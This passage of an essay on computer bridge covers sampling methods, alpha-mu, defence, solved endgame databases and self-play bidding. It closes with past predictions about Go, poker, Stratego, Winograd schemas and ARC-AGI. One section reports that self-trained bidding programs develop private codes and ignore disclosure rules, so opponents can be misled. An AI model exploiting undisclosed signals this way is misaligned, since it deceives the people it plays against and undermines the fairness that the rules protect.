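A larger test showed a clearer but still modest gain. *Optimizing αμ* (Cazenave, Legras and Ventos, 2021) compared the two methods on 10,000 deals in seven notrump, where declarer must win every trick. Against defenders using ordinary sampling, the two declarers' results differed on 757 deals, and alpha-mu won 55% of those, a net gain of about 77 contracts in 10,000. Both methods stopped improving as the sample grew, but alpha-mu levelled off at a higher success rate. It also did better with the same computing time, although looking more than two turns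 ahead brought no further improvement. Strategy fusion and non-locality are therefore limits of ordinary sampling that another method can at least partly remove.

Cazenave and colleagues rate the best programs closer to good amateurs than to professionals, and they partly blame these two errors. In tests, two quite different fixes each gained little on ordinary deals, which suggests that the errors account for only a small part of any such gap. But the errors may matter more than the tests show, because neither fix is complete and computer defenders may not exploit a declarer's mistakes as human experts would.

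Alpha-mu also unrealistically assumes that the defenders can see every card, so it underestimates declarer's chances and has no reason to set traps. Bethe (2010) notes in *The State of Automated Bridge Play* that experts often choose a play that gives an opponent the chance to make a mistake. Ordinary sampling has the same weakness. In one of Cazenave and Ventos's examples, a program throws away declarer's king of spades because a defender's ace would always beat it if the cards were visible. In a real game, declarer could lead a small spade from dummy towards the king, and the defender might not play the ace.

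Information-set search is meant to model what each player knows. An information set is the group of all the layouts that look the same to a player, and the program chooses one action for the whole group. Modelling the other players is difficult because East does not know which cards South holds, so a program playing South must consider layouts that its own hand rules out but that East still thinks possible. Bouzy and colleagues argue that a program that samples those layouts spends much of its time on ones far from the real layout. They judge the approach inefficient except on toy games.

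They tried a simpler alternative, in which the program plays out each sampled deal with hidden hands, using ordinary sampling to choose every card. This gained about half a trick a deal in notrump play without an auction. But the program must draw new samples at every turn of every sampled deal. If ordinary sampling solves 650 positions to choose a card, using the same sample size at both levels would require solving about 22 million positions (650² × 52).

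It is unclear how much any of these repairs contributed to NooK's win over the champions in 2022. Ventos worked at NukkAI, the company that built NooK, while developing alpha-mu, but the papers on alpha-mu came out before the match and don't describe NooK. Any result against a fixed set of defenders also calls for caution, because alpha-mu's results in the 2021 tests changed with the defenders. Alpha-mu and WBridge5 declared the same deals, and among the deals where their results differed, alpha-mu won 70% against defenders who could see all the cards but only 43% against WBridge5. WBridge5's developer suggested that this may be because his program, as declarer, partly uses itself as a model of the defence.

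### Why defence is harder

A defender sees 26 cards, as declarer does, but controls only 13 of them. The rest of the defence is up to a partner who sees a different hand and has to work out the situation separately.

Sampling handles this badly because it treats both partners' cards and decisions as if one player controlled them. Suppose a defender needs his partner to lead a heart next. He could play a card that clearly signals for a heart or one that signals nothing. In a double-dummy calculation, partner can see every hand and will lead the heart in either case, so the two cards score the same. At the table, partner can't see every hand, so playing the card that signals nothing may let declarer make the contract.

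Ginsberg describes good defence as making it hard for partner to go wrong and easy for declarer to do so. To play that way, a program must work out how each sampled deal looks to the other players, who are also reasoning about hidden cards. An experimental version of GIB did this, but the extra computation left time for far fewer samples, and the program played about 0.05 IMPs a deal worse. Faster computers may have changed that trade-off. Bethe describes another attempt, by Frank and Basin, that solved many more defensive problems but made the search ten times slower, too slow for practical use.

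In one respect, though, sampling suits defenders better than declarers. Ginsberg's records of championship play show that human defenders made fewer double-dummy mistakes than declarers from the fourth trick onwards. Defenders can signal to each other and usually have fewer high cards between them, so each can often work out what the other holds. The assumption that all the cards are visible is therefore closer to the truth for defenders, and GIB continued to use ordinary sampling in defence. The remaining errors are hard to fix, however, because they concern what each partner can work out from the other's cards.

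### Reading the auction

Every method based on sampling also depends on dealing the right hands. Suppose declarer and dummy hold 26 of the pack's 40 high-card points, and West made an opening bid that requires at least 12. East can have no more than two points, so West must hold any missing king. A program that cannot interpret West's bid will deal a missing king to East in about half of its samples, and improving the later search will not correct this.

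GIB first turns the auction into restrictions on each player's hand. It then deals hands that meet those restrictions and runs its own bidding rules on each deal to check whether the players would have made the bids they did. This works only if the opponents bid roughly by GIB's rules. If they use an unfamiliar convention, GIB may throw out the real layout and keep many impossible ones. A program can also go wrong by taking a bid too literally, as Micro Bridge did in 2015 when it ruled out the true position of a king.

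The cards played give further evidence. If West would normally have played the king of a suit but didn't, he probably doesn't have it, so GIB gives less weight to deals in which he does. Ideally, GIB would work out what each player would have done at every play, but Ginsberg found that impractical.

Better information about the auction can help as much as better search. When GIB's success on the Bridge Master deals rose from 56% to 64%, about a third of the improvement seemed to come from human-written explanations of the opponents' bids and opening leads. Cazenave and Ventos removed the problem of interpreting the auction from their first tests of alpha-mu by using the same auction on every deal, one notrump followed by three notrump, and applying the same restrictions to the real and sampled hands. The program's assumptions about the hidden hands were therefore right on average, which they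 may not be against an unfamiliar pair.

### Solving every ending in advance

Partition search solves one deal at a time, while the method in *Set-Based Retrograde Analysis* works backwards to solve all of them. It starts with endings in which each player has one card left, uses those answers to solve the endings with two cards each, and so on. After solving an ending, it replaces as many low cards as possible with x's and checks that every ending of that pattern has the same result. It then stores the pattern and skips the other endings it covers.

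By 2025 it had solved about 10³⁰ endings with 28 cards left, or 2 × 10¹⁷ if equivalent endings are counted only once. The stored answers take up 1.4 TiB, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. One pattern covers almost three trillion endings. The researchers planned to continue to all 52 cards and thought this was possible with modern technology.

In *Scaling and Validating Set-Based Retrograde Analysis* (2026), Stone, Sturtevant and Schaeffer reported completing the 32-card endings but were more cautious about the rest. Adding one card to each hand had increased the storage twentyfold, to 28 TiB. The calculation used up to about 20,000 processor cores at once, and the team had to restart it after a consistency check revealed an error.

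Stone and colleagues now expect the 48- or 52-card database to be the largest. They had previously expected it to be the one for 40 or 44 cards, partly because there are fewer ways to divide the suits among the players as the deal approaches a full pack. They tested this on the parts of their databases that correspond to miniature packs, with two to eight cards in each suit. The databases did grow more slowly as each miniature pack neared completion, but the slowdown seemed weaker in the larger packs. The researchers think 36 cards is probably the most they can finish within a year with their present resources. The full set may take another decade or two unless someone finds a better algorithm, though they say the world's largest computers may already be powerful enough.

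Even a complete database would not solve bridge, because it would contain only the results of play with every hand visible. Programs can already calculate those results quickly for any single deal. In the earlier example, the database would show line A winning whether West or East has the queen, so a program that averaged its results would still choose line A.

The database could still be very useful because it can return the results for a large set of deals at once. A program might then consider every possible layout instead of a sample that could miss rare ones. The database could also speed up methods such as alpha-mu, which need double-dummy results at the end of each line they examine. Stone and colleagues intend to use the databases in programs that can beat the strongest human players at the whole game, and are especially interested in bidding.

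For bidding, a database could give the number of tricks two hands would take together if everyone could see the cards, but not what a partner's bid means or how two partners with a limited number of bids should describe their hands to each other. GIB chose between bids by sampling deals and using its own rules to predict how each auction would continue. It then scored the final contract with double-dummy analysis. Ginsberg found that if those rules were slightly too cautious, each partner expected the other to bid cautiously and compensated by bidding more aggressively, so together they bid too high.

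## Why is bidding with a partner hard to learn by self-play?

In self-play, a program can learn from millions of practice auctions what its partner's bids mean, so this seems a natural cure for GIB's overbidding. Programs trained this way have outbid WBridge5, the researchers' standard opponent. But they learn these meanings with a single partner, so the meanings may be useless with any other. The rules also require players to explain their bids to opponents, and meanings learned this way are hard to explain.

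### How a bid uses up room

There are only 35 possible bids, and because each must outrank the last, every bid rules out some of the others.

Suppose North opens one spade, South raises to three spades and North bids four, while East and West pass throughout. In Standard American Yellow Card (SAYC), a simple system popular with casual partners online, one spade shows at least 12 high-card points and five spades. South's raise shows support for spades and about 11 points, which is most of what North needs to decide whether to bid game.

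The raise also uses up a lot of bidding room. Fourteen bids lie between one spade and four spades, and the partners can use any selection of them, so there are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 routes from one to the other. After South's jump to three spades, only four bids remain below four spades, which leaves 2⁴ = 16 routes. A raise to two spades would have left nine bids and 512 routes, but it shows a weaker hand. Even 16,384 routes are far fewer than the 635 billion hands a player can hold.

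With a weak hand and seven diamonds, East might use up the room himself by jumping to three diamonds over one spade. That would leave North and South only six bids below four spades, or 64 routes to it if we ignore doubles. *Joint Policy Search for Multi-agent Collaboration with Imperfect Information* (Tian, Gong and Jiang, 2020) gives a similar example. An opening bid of two hearts used to show a very strong hand, but now it usually shows a weak hand with long hearts, because chances to obstruct the opponents come up more often than very strong hands.

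Partners need to exchange information in the bidding because the number of tricks they can take depends heavily on each other's cards. Rong, Qin and An (2019), in *Competitive Bridge Bidding with Deep Neural Networks*, fixed one player's hand, dealt the partner 1,000 different hands and worked out how many tricks the pair could take with all the cards visible. In about 90% of cases, the spread was more than 1.5 tricks. When they fixed both partners' hands and varied the opponents' cards, the spread was usually below one trick. But the opponents also hear every bid, so a pair that describes its hands more fully than it needs to gives the defenders information they can use during the play.

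### Private codes

In games between two opponents, such as chess, self-play benefits from the fact that if neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, both are already playing as well as possible. Lockhart, Burch and colleagues (2020) explain in *Human-Agent Cooperation in Bridge Bidding* that this isn't true of partners. Each may have nothing to gain by changing alone but a great deal to gain by changing together.

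In a tiny version of bridge, one player has a strong hand or a weak one, with equal probability, and bids either one club or one diamond. The partner hears the bid, then either bids game or stops. The pair scores 1 for bidding game with the strong hand or stopping with the weak one, and 0 otherwise.

Agent A practises with a copy of itself and comes to bid one club with weak hands and one diamond with strong ones. Agent B, trained separately, settles on the reverse. Their average scores are:

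| | A hears the bid | B hears the bid |
|---|---|---|
| A makes the bid | 1 | 0 |
| B makes the bid | 0 | 1 |

Agents A and B each communicate perfectly with a copy of themselves but misunderstand each other every time. More self-play won't help, because if one copy of A tries B's code while the other keeps the old one, their score drops from 1 to 0. With two signals, separately trained agents have an even chance of settling on the same code. With eight kinds of hand and eight signals, there are 40,320 perfect codes, and two agents picking codes at random would understand each other only an eighth of the time, which is no better than guessing.

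Copies can also get stuck on a poor code. Tian and colleagues tested a game in which one player sees a number and sends a string of zeros and ones, and the partner must work out the number from the string. A common learning method averaged 0.60 out of 1 with strings of three digits. With seven digits, which allow 128 possible numbers, it averaged 0.02, barely better than a random guess, because the partners had failed to agree on what most of the strings meant.

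Their remedy, joint policy search, tries changes to both partners' strategies at once. It works out how a few linked changes would affect the overall score without evaluating the whole game again, and keeps the best combination. Starting from the results of another method that had averaged at least 0.85, it reached a perfect score at every length tested. Tian and colleagues prove that the exact version never makes a pair worse in purely cooperative games. The proof doesn't cover bridge, where the pair has opponents and the program can examine only a sample of the possible deals.

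Partners who develop a good private code still have to disclose it to their opponents. Human pairs provide a summary in advance and explain individual bids during the auction, and some have hundreds of pages of notes. A neural network has no such notes, so researchers have to reconstruct its system from the hands on which it makes each bid, as Tian and colleagues did for their program's opening bids. The program opened one heart with 4 to 16 points and four to six hearts, while SAYC requires at least 12 points and five hearts. It opened two clubs with 6 to 13 points and at least five clubs, while SAYC requires at least 22 points.

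An opponent could use such a list, but it covers only the first bid, and there are about 10⁴⁷ possible auctions. A program could perhaps explain a later bid by sampling hands on which it would have made that bid and describing what the hands have in common. But a range such as "4 to 16 points" may leave out the pattern that matters, for example that the weakest hands always have six hearts.

When people play bridge, using an undisclosed code is cheating. *A Bayesian framework for analyzing alleged cheating in sports through hidden codes* (2024) warns that the illegal information may look minor to someone who doesn't play, and that its effect is easy to underestimate. A program with a private code would have the same advantage without intending to deceive anyone.

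### Learning to beat WBridge5

The first neural networks for bidding were trained on a much easier version of the problem. In Yeh and Lin's *Automatic Bridge Bidding Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the program bid without a human system and did better than WBridge5, but the opponents always passed and an auction could contain at most five bids. Rong and colleagues found that more than 83% of expert auctions are longer than that. Tian and colleagues adapted the 2016 program to play against opponents who bid, and their own self-play program beat it by 2.99 IMPs a deal.

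Rong and colleagues allowed all four players to bid. They trained one network to estimate the partner's cards and another to choose a bid, using about a million deals from expert tournaments. The networks then practised on two million random deals against earlier versions of themselves. In a test of 10,000 deals, they beat the version that had only imitated experts by 2.3 IMPs a deal. Adding the estimate of the partner's cards improved the score by 1.1 IMPs in a similar test. However, two later groups found that training a network to predict those cards did not improve its bidding.

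Tian and colleagues trained a bidding program without human auctions. They began with ordinary self-play, then added joint policy search, which looks for changes to both partners' bids, to a small share of the practice games. The search covered the player's turn, an opponent's and the partner's. Against ten separately trained self-play programs, the improved program won by 0.66 IMPs a deal. A version that searched for changes to only one partner's bids won by 0.37, and one that practised for longer without any search won by 0.27. In ordinary self-play, a network with ten times as many layers was no better. The limit therefore seems to come more from the training method than from the size of the network.

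Lockhart and colleagues first trained a network on a million deals that WBridge5 had bid using SAYC, and it learned to predict WBridge5's bids with 93.9% accuracy. A search like GIB's then looked for better bids, using the network instead of GIB's handwritten rules. The network learned to imitate the search's choices, and the process repeated. This should cure GIB's tendency to overcompensate, because when one partner becomes bolder, the next round of training takes that into account.

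*A Simple, Solid, and Reproducible Baseline for Bridge Bidding AI* (Kita, Koyamada and colleagues, 2024) describes a simpler method. The program first learned by imitation from the same million deals, then by self-play against opponents drawn from all its earlier versions. In ordinary self-play, later versions sometimes lost to earlier ones because they had learned to beat only their latest opponent. Varying the opponents prevented this. Kita and colleagues published their code and trained models.

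| Program | Learned first from | Deals against WBridge5 | Margin, IMPs a deal | Lead needed to rule out luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rong and colleagues | Expert auctions | 64 | +0.25 | 1.35 |
| Gong, Jiang and Tian, 2019 | Self-play | 64 | +0.41 | 1.35 |
| Tian and colleagues | Self-play | 1,000 | +0.63 | 0.43 |
| Lockhart and colleagues | WBridge5's auctions | 10,000 | +0.85 | 0.10 |
| Kita and colleagues | WBridge5's auctions | 1,000 | +1.24 | 0.37 |

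The last column uses each study's own standard error for the three larger tests and the earlier spread of 5.5 IMPs a deal for the two short ones. The 64-deal results show very little. The other three leads are real, but their ranking is less certain. Kita and colleagues' program scored 0.39 IMPs a deal more than Lockhart and colleagues', and luck alone could produce a difference almost that large. The two groups also set WBridge5 to use different bidding systems.

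Tian and colleagues say their margin gives a 99.8% chance of winning a standard match. That figure is consistent with a match of 1,000 deals. With the same spread in scores per deal, the program would have about a 77% chance of winning a 64-deal match.

Researchers also disagree about whether human auctions are necessary. Gong, Jiang and Tian reported beating WBridge5 without them. Kita and colleagues could not reproduce this despite trying many settings, and their program lost to WBridge5 when they left out the imitation stage. The code repository *brl* lists a model trained only by imitation that lost to WBridge5 by 0.56 IMPs a deal, one trained only by self-play that lost by 0.64, and one trained by both that won by 0.88. Tian and colleagues' larger test suggests that self-play alone can beat WBridge5, at least with joint policy search. Imitation seems to make this much easier, probably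 because the partners start with a workable language and don't have to invent one.

*Bridge Bidding via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Belief Monte Carlo Search* (2024) describes another system that combines imitation, self-play and search. It beat WBridge5 by 0.98 IMPs a deal. No bidding result from 2025 or 2026 seems to have passed the 2024 margins. The bridge programs that language models wrote in 2026 lost heavily to WBridge5. *Set-Based Retrograde Analysis* claims that bidding has made "virtually no progress" since 1996, which is hard to reconcile with the table unless progress means better bidding in the complete game.

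### What a win over WBridge5 shows

None of these margins comes from complete games of bridge, because the researchers replaced the card play with the double-dummy result. That result is fairly accurate on average. When Rong and colleagues compared it with about a million expert results, the number of tricks matched on 55% of deals and differed by at most one on more than 90%. But one trick often decides whether a contract succeeds.

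Double-dummy scoring also changes which bids are good. It assumes the defenders can see all the cards, so a long, informative auction doesn't hurt the bidders, and they gain nothing from a vague one that would leave real defenders guessing. The learning programs trained under this scoring, whereas WBridge5 bids for the real game, and Tian and colleagues acknowledge that this is unfair to WBridge5. The effect may be small, however. A human expert who reviewed some of Lockhart and colleagues' deals thought it explained little, if any, of their program's gain.

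The lack of disclosure is a more serious problem. Lockhart and colleagues state that, like earlier researchers, they ignored the rules on disclosure and permitted systems. If a learning program opens two clubs on a hand with 8 points, WBridge5 may take this to show a very strong hand and bid accordingly. Some of the learning program's margin could therefore come from confusion that the rules exist to prevent. The learning program may also misread WBridge5's bids, which could reduce its margin.

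Lockhart and colleagues partly tested for this by looking at the deals, about a fifth of the total, where one side never bid whichever programs were playing. Neither pair could gain on these deals by confusing opponents in a contested auction, yet their best program still led by 0.37 IMPs a deal. It had become better at bidding with its partner, but these deals are too different from the rest to show how much of its 0.85 IMP lead over all deals came from that.

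It is also unclear how WBridge5 compares with experts. It won the computer championship six times between 2005 and 2018, but lost its 2019 semi-final to Micro Bridge by 182 to 140, according to the ACBL. Rong and colleagues think the best programs like it still play worse than top experts, probably because of their bidding. Kita and colleagues question whether WBridge5 is still a demanding opponent.

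A lead of 1.24 IMPs a deal is large by human standards, since Tian and colleagues put the difference between a top professional team and an advanced amateur one at about 1.5. But we can't place the learning programs on the human scale without knowing where WBridge5 stands on it. Even then, a program that exploits WBridge5's weaknesses might gain much less against people who don't share them.

### Playing with a stranger

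Programs in the World Computer-Bridge Championship never had to bid with an unfamiliar partner. To test this ability, Lockhart and colleagues trained one version of their program with a fixed imitation of WBridge5 as its partner and another with copies of itself. They then paired each version with WBridge5 and with a copy of itself, over 10,000 deals. The figures are gains in IMPs per deal over WBridge5 in the same seats.

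| Partner in training | With WBridge5 | With a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of WBridge5 | +0.48 | +0.56 |
| Copies of itself | +0.12 | +0.85 |

Training with copies raised the program's score by 0.29 IMPs when its partner was a copy and lowered it by 0.36 when its partner was WBridge5. The program was still about as good a partner for WBridge5 as another WBridge5, so it had not become unintelligible the way the agents in the two-signal game did.

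The training method helps to explain why. It multiplies the old probability of each bid by a factor that depends on how well the bid did in the search:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(V / (t√R))

Here V is the bid's total score over R sampled deals, and t controls how quickly the program's bidding changes. In training, t was 300 and R was at most 30. Suppose the program has two possible bids and makes the usual one 90% of the time, but the other scores 60 points more per deal in the search. Over 30 deals, V is 1,800 higher for the better bid, so the factor is exp(1,800 / (300 × √30)) ≈ 3. That raises the better bid's share only from 10% to 25%. The search also ignores any bid that the program would make less than once in 10,000 times. The program's bidding system can therefore change gradually from SAYC but is unlikely to switch suddenly to a completely different code.

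Lockhart and colleagues also tested the version trained with the imitation of WBridge5 as a partner for a human expert from their own team. On each of 32 deals, the expert played every seat twice, once with the program and once with WBridge5, without being told at the start which was which. The expert did better with the program by 0.97 IMPs a deal, but the standard error of 0.76 was too large to establish an advantage. The expert reported that the program followed SAYC and tended towards simple, direct auctions, which are less likely to go wrong if partners interpret a bid slightly differently.

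Hanabi is a purer example of the same problem. In this cooperative card game, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints about colours and numbers. Good players give these hints extra meaning. A hint about one card may, by agreement, mean that a player should play another. Teams of identical programs score highly, but teams of separately trained programs do worse because they may not share these agreements.

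*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) measures these conventions by comparing how often a play succeeds with how often it would succeed if hints had only their literal meaning. People gained more from conventions than any of the programs did. Most of their advantage came from hints that pointed to a card other than the one described. The programs never learned to use such hints. The programs come in five levels, the first of which uses no conventions. On the conventions that both people and programs used, people did no better than the second level.

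How much a convention helps also depends on who uses it. In *The Convention Gap* (2026), a simple player that always played the card just hinted succeeded 15.5 percentage points more often than expected from the literal meaning of the hints. A more cautious player with a different partner gained only 1.65 points.

In Hanabi, partners who have never played together can start from the literal meanings of hints, because the rules fix those meanings. Literal meanings help less in bridge. A bid of two spades is literally an offer to play in spades, and Tian and colleagues' program learned a partly natural system in which many bids named a long suit. But an opening bid of two clubs in SAYC is unrelated to the opener's club length, and partners who treated every bid as a literal offer would lose most of the benefit of conventions.

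Another approach is to tell all the players the conventions. In some of its Hanabi experiments, *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) gives language models a short list of rules that a community of human players has agreed on. The rules specify, for example, which card a hint refers to and how to warn a partner not to discard a card. SAYC could serve the same purpose for bridge.

Meta's program Cicero plays Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of alliances and negotiation. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* lists it as a landmark alongside AlphaGo and Libratus. Cicero learned from records of human games and then improved by self-play, with a penalty for straying too far from what people would do. It could then cooperate with human players because it predicted that they would act like people and not like copies of itself.

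Lockhart and colleagues' results with WBridge5 are good evidence that the same remedy works in bridge up to a point. Extending it to human partners is harder because Lockhart and colleagues' method needs a large set of auctions in which everyone uses the same conventions, and expert records mix many systems. A program that imitated them all might treat two hearts as weak on one deal and strong on the next. Staying close to existing conventions may also rule out better ones, which would matter to a team trying to beat experts.

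Such a team could consist entirely of copies, so it would not need to bid with strangers. It would still have to understand its opponents' bids, which none of the four main programs in the table above can do. Their networks receive the player's own cards, the bidding so far and the scoring conditions, but nothing about what the opponents' bids mean. The input is the same whether the opponents play two hearts as weak or as strong, and further self-play cannot correct this. Researchers could add a description of the opponents' system to the input and train the program against many different systems, but they would first need enough auctions or written rules to represent the variety of systems that expert pairs use.

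## What became of earlier claims that a task was beyond machines?

People once gave plausible reasons why Go, poker and several tests of reasoning would stay hard for computers, but machines have since mastered most of them. Usually the reason was true of the programs of the time and stopped mattering when someone found a different method. The reasons for expecting bridge to stay hard, its hidden cards and the need to understand a partner, are about as plausible as those earlier ones were. However, a few of the earlier claims held for decades, and lists of tasks that machines have mastered tend to omit the claims that still hold.

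### Go before 2016

In 1997, after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, the astrophysicist and Go enthusiast Piet Hut told a reporter, "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go". AlphaGo did so 19 years later, and the reporter then recalled Hut's prediction in an article that Deccan Herald reprinted.

One of the pessimists' two main reasons was that a player has far more choices at each turn in Go than in chess. According to a 2002 New York Times article quoted on Slashdot, a computer would take an estimated 30,000 years to look as far ahead in Go as Deep Blue could in chess in three seconds. If computers doubled in speed every two years, speeding them up by that factor of about 3 × 10¹¹ would take 38 doublings, or 76 years. So a hundred years was a sensible estimate for a program that worked like Deep Blue.

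The other reason was that programs could not work out who was winning. A chess program can make a rough estimate by counting the pieces, but Go stones are all identical, and the value of each depends on patterns across the board. ChessBase's *Forget chess* (2002) reported that no Go program played better than a casual player.

Around 2006, programmers found a way around the second problem. Their programs played the game to the end many times using largely random moves, counted how often each side won, and then spent more time on the moves that did best. A decade after Deep Blue's win, Scientific American's *Silicon Smackdown* reported that a new algorithm could take on strong human players. IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* reported that in August 2009 the program Fuego had a professional named Chou in serious trouble on a small nine-by-nine board, although it had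 been given only the basic rules. AlphaGo kept this kind of search and added neural networks.

Go was therefore a limit of method that gave way in two stages, about ten years apart. Anyone following the programs could see the gap closing before 2016, but the last step was still abrupt. A leading program lost an even match to a strong amateur in 2014, and AlphaGo beat the European champion 5–0 in October 2015. (People have since found traps that beat even the best Go programs.)

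### Arimaa, a game meant to defeat computers

Omar Syed, a computer engineer, responded to Deep Blue's victory by inventing a game that he hoped would be enjoyable for people and difficult for computers. He published the game, Arimaa, in 2002. Syed (2015) recalls offering $10,000 for a program that could beat the top human players before 2020. The program had to run on an ordinary desktop computer.

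Arimaa uses a chess set, but a player may take up to four steps in a turn, so an average turn offers about 17,000 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess. Wu explains in *Designing a Winning Arimaa Program* why this is a greater problem for computers than for people. The pieces move only one square at a time, so the board changes slowly and people can plan ahead. Captures are also harder to force than in chess, so a program that mainly counts pieces has little information to use.

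According to the game's website, Arimaa, the prize was offered in the hope of encouraging "radically different ways" of reproducing human skill. At first, such methods seemed necessary. In 2004 Syed himself beat the program Bomb 8–0, according to ICGA's *Arimaa Computer Championship Challenge 2004*. Bomb won the first five computer championships but lost the contest against people each time, its programmer recalls (Fotland, 2015).

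In 2015 David Wu's program SHARP beat three strong players by seven games to two. It had the same basic design as a chess program. Wu had improved its search by using expert games to determine which moves to examine first, so SHARP could spend less time on the others. He also improved its handwritten rules for judging a position. One new rule, worth nearly 80 rating points, favored positions where each piece stood near the opposing pieces it could most easily beat. Programmers who had tried very different methods, including the random play-outs that worked in Go, had no significant success.

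Computers seem to have taken so long to win at Arimaa in large part because few capable people worked on it. Fotland stopped working on Bomb after 2005, yet it remained computer champion until 2008, which would be unlikely if many capable people had been competing. SHARP's ratings also show that slow progress can be a misleading guide to future progress. At the slower of the two speeds Wu lists, its rating rose from 2035 in 2010 to 2172 in 2014, about 34 points a year. It then jumped to 2487 in 2015, which would have taken until about 2023 at the earlier rate. Wu told Harvard SEAS that one experiment had, by luck, produced a huge improvement.

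Nine games are too few to settle who was better, because a program exactly as good as its opponents would win at least seven of them about 9% of the time. Wu thought SHARP was competitive with the top players or slightly favoured, but not clearly dominant.

### No-limit poker

Poker players have to act on incomplete information, and their opponents try to mislead them. A program can't choose the best action from the current position alone, because the value of a bluff depends on how often the player bluffs. The two-player no-limit game has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, too many to work through even once.

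In 2015 the program Claudico played 80,000 hands of poker against four leading professionals. Brown and Sandholm (2015), in *Claudico*, put the computing behind it at more than a million core hours. Crowe (2015), in *Humans Cruise to $732,713 Win Over Poker AI*, reports that it still lost by $732,713 in chips. That is about $9 a hand, and Claudico's makers regarded the result as a statistical tie. Michael Bowling, who had developed a rival program, now expected a computer to beat the top players within one to three years. "Up to this point, we just didn't know how close we were," he said in ZME Science's *Computer squares off against professional poker players*.

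Bowling was right. In January 2017 Libratus beat four professionals by $1,766,250 over 120,000 hands, or about $15 a hand, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. His forecast was much better than Hut's, probably because he had just seen the result of a long match over the whole game, and nobody has had comparable evidence about bridge.

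Tuomas Sandholm and his students had scrapped Claudico and started again, as Communications of the ACM reports. Brown and Sandholm (2017) describe how the new program worked:

1. Before the match, Libratus computed a strategy for a simplified game that treated similar hands and similar bets as the same.
2. When a real hand reached its later stages, Libratus worked out that part again in much more detail. It chose a plan meant to leave the opponent no better off than the original strategy would, whatever cards the opponent held.
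3. Each night, it computed replies to some of the bet sizes that the professionals had used most and that the original strategy lacked.

The second step deals with non-locality, which is also a problem for bridge programs. Brown and Sandholm tested this step against the previous leading program. The precomputed strategy alone lost by 8 thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory bet) per hand, with a margin of error of 15, while Libratus with the detailed solving won by 63, with a margin of 28. The detailed solving therefore accounts for most of the improvement, although both versions needed a supercomputer.

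Two years later a related program, Pluribus, beat professionals in games against five of them at once, and needed much less computing power to play. According to Mind Matters' *Can the AI Poker Champ Improve Real-World Decisions?* (2019), Noam Brown said many AI researchers hadn't thought this possible with his team's techniques.

### Stratego from 2022 to 2025

The methods that won at poker didn't work for Stratego. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that these methods need more computation as the amount of hidden information grows. A player in Texas hold'em, the form of poker that Libratus played, holds one of 1,326 possible hands, while a Stratego player can arrange the 40 pieces in more than 10³³ ways.

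In 2022 the company DeepMind built DeepNash, a Stratego program that learned by self-play and did not use search (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022, *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*). To keep the program from learning to beat only its latest opponent, the researchers penalised it for departing too far from a reference strategy. Once its strategy had settled, that strategy became the new reference, and the process started again. DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the website Gravon and reached third place.

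Sokota and colleagues state that the best people remained ahead of the machines despite that apparent near-victory. They say Stratego may be the only classical game where an effort this large, with dozens of researchers and millions of dollars' worth of computing, had failed to produce superhuman play.

Their own program, Ataraxos, cost a few thousand dollars to train. Its training also limited how far its strategy could move, but made large changes early and smaller ones later. Unlike DeepNash, it searched during games, using its network for predicting hidden pieces. The match against Pim Niemeijer was a demanding test because the games were spread over three weeks and he knew the program would not adapt to him. He had time to look for the kind of habits that Phillip Martin exploited in the bridge program Jack. Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 games against people attending the 2025 world championship.

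The better program cost far less to train, so a shortage of computing power can't have held DeepNash back. In 2026, a program mastered another game of hidden information at a similarly low cost. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* describes training the program on four graphics processors for seven days. It then came first in all ten weekly rankings of a two-month trial.

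The poker methods would need a lot of computation in bridge too, but Ataraxos shows that other methods can handle even more hidden information. Sokota and colleagues also set new records for programs at Hanabi and at dou dizhu, a Chinese card game in which two players cooperate against a third. But the dou dizhu partners were copies of one program and their opponents were other programs, so the games did not test how well it plays with strangers or against experts.

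### Winograd schemas

Some people expected language to be harder than any game because it draws on knowledge of the whole world. In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test based on pairs of sentences that differ by a word or two. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" means the trophy. If "large" becomes "small", "it" means the suitcase. People see this at once, apparently because they know how objects fit into containers. A rule such as "choose the nearest noun" gets only one sentence of each pair right.

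*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that six programs tried 60 similar pronoun problems at the only competition, in 2016, and the best scored 58%. Most of the others relied on knowledge their makers had written by hand for the published examples, and they did no better than chance on new ones. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) reports that the first program to beat chance on the original test scored 57.1%, in 2018. Scores then reached 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November, against about 95% for people. The difference was that the later programs were language models that had also been trained on problems like those in the test.

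In 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Ernest Davis, one of the test's creators, that it would inspire clever tricks for this one kind of sentence without bringing machines closer to understanding. Davis and his co-authors now agree. Of the 273 sentences in the standard set, 37 could be answered from word associations alone. In one, the thing to be "repaired" is either a tree or a roof, and people write about repairing roofs far more often than about repairing trees. Other researchers found that the models' scores fell significantly under stricter testing.

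Kocijan and colleagues concluded that the problem of common sense remained unsolved. Their examples of mistakes date from 2022, so they are poor evidence about current models. But they were right that a program could pass this test without much common sense.

### ARC-AGI and FrontierMath

AI systems have taken much less time to master more recent tests. ARC-AGI is a series of puzzles meant to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. In the first two versions, the system sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Critics thought language models would do badly because the models depended on patterns in their training data. On ARC-AGI-2, the best scores rose from about 3% in May 2025 to above 90% in 2026.

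ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small interactive games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out both the goal and how to reach it. People can solve all of them. The best model scored about 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

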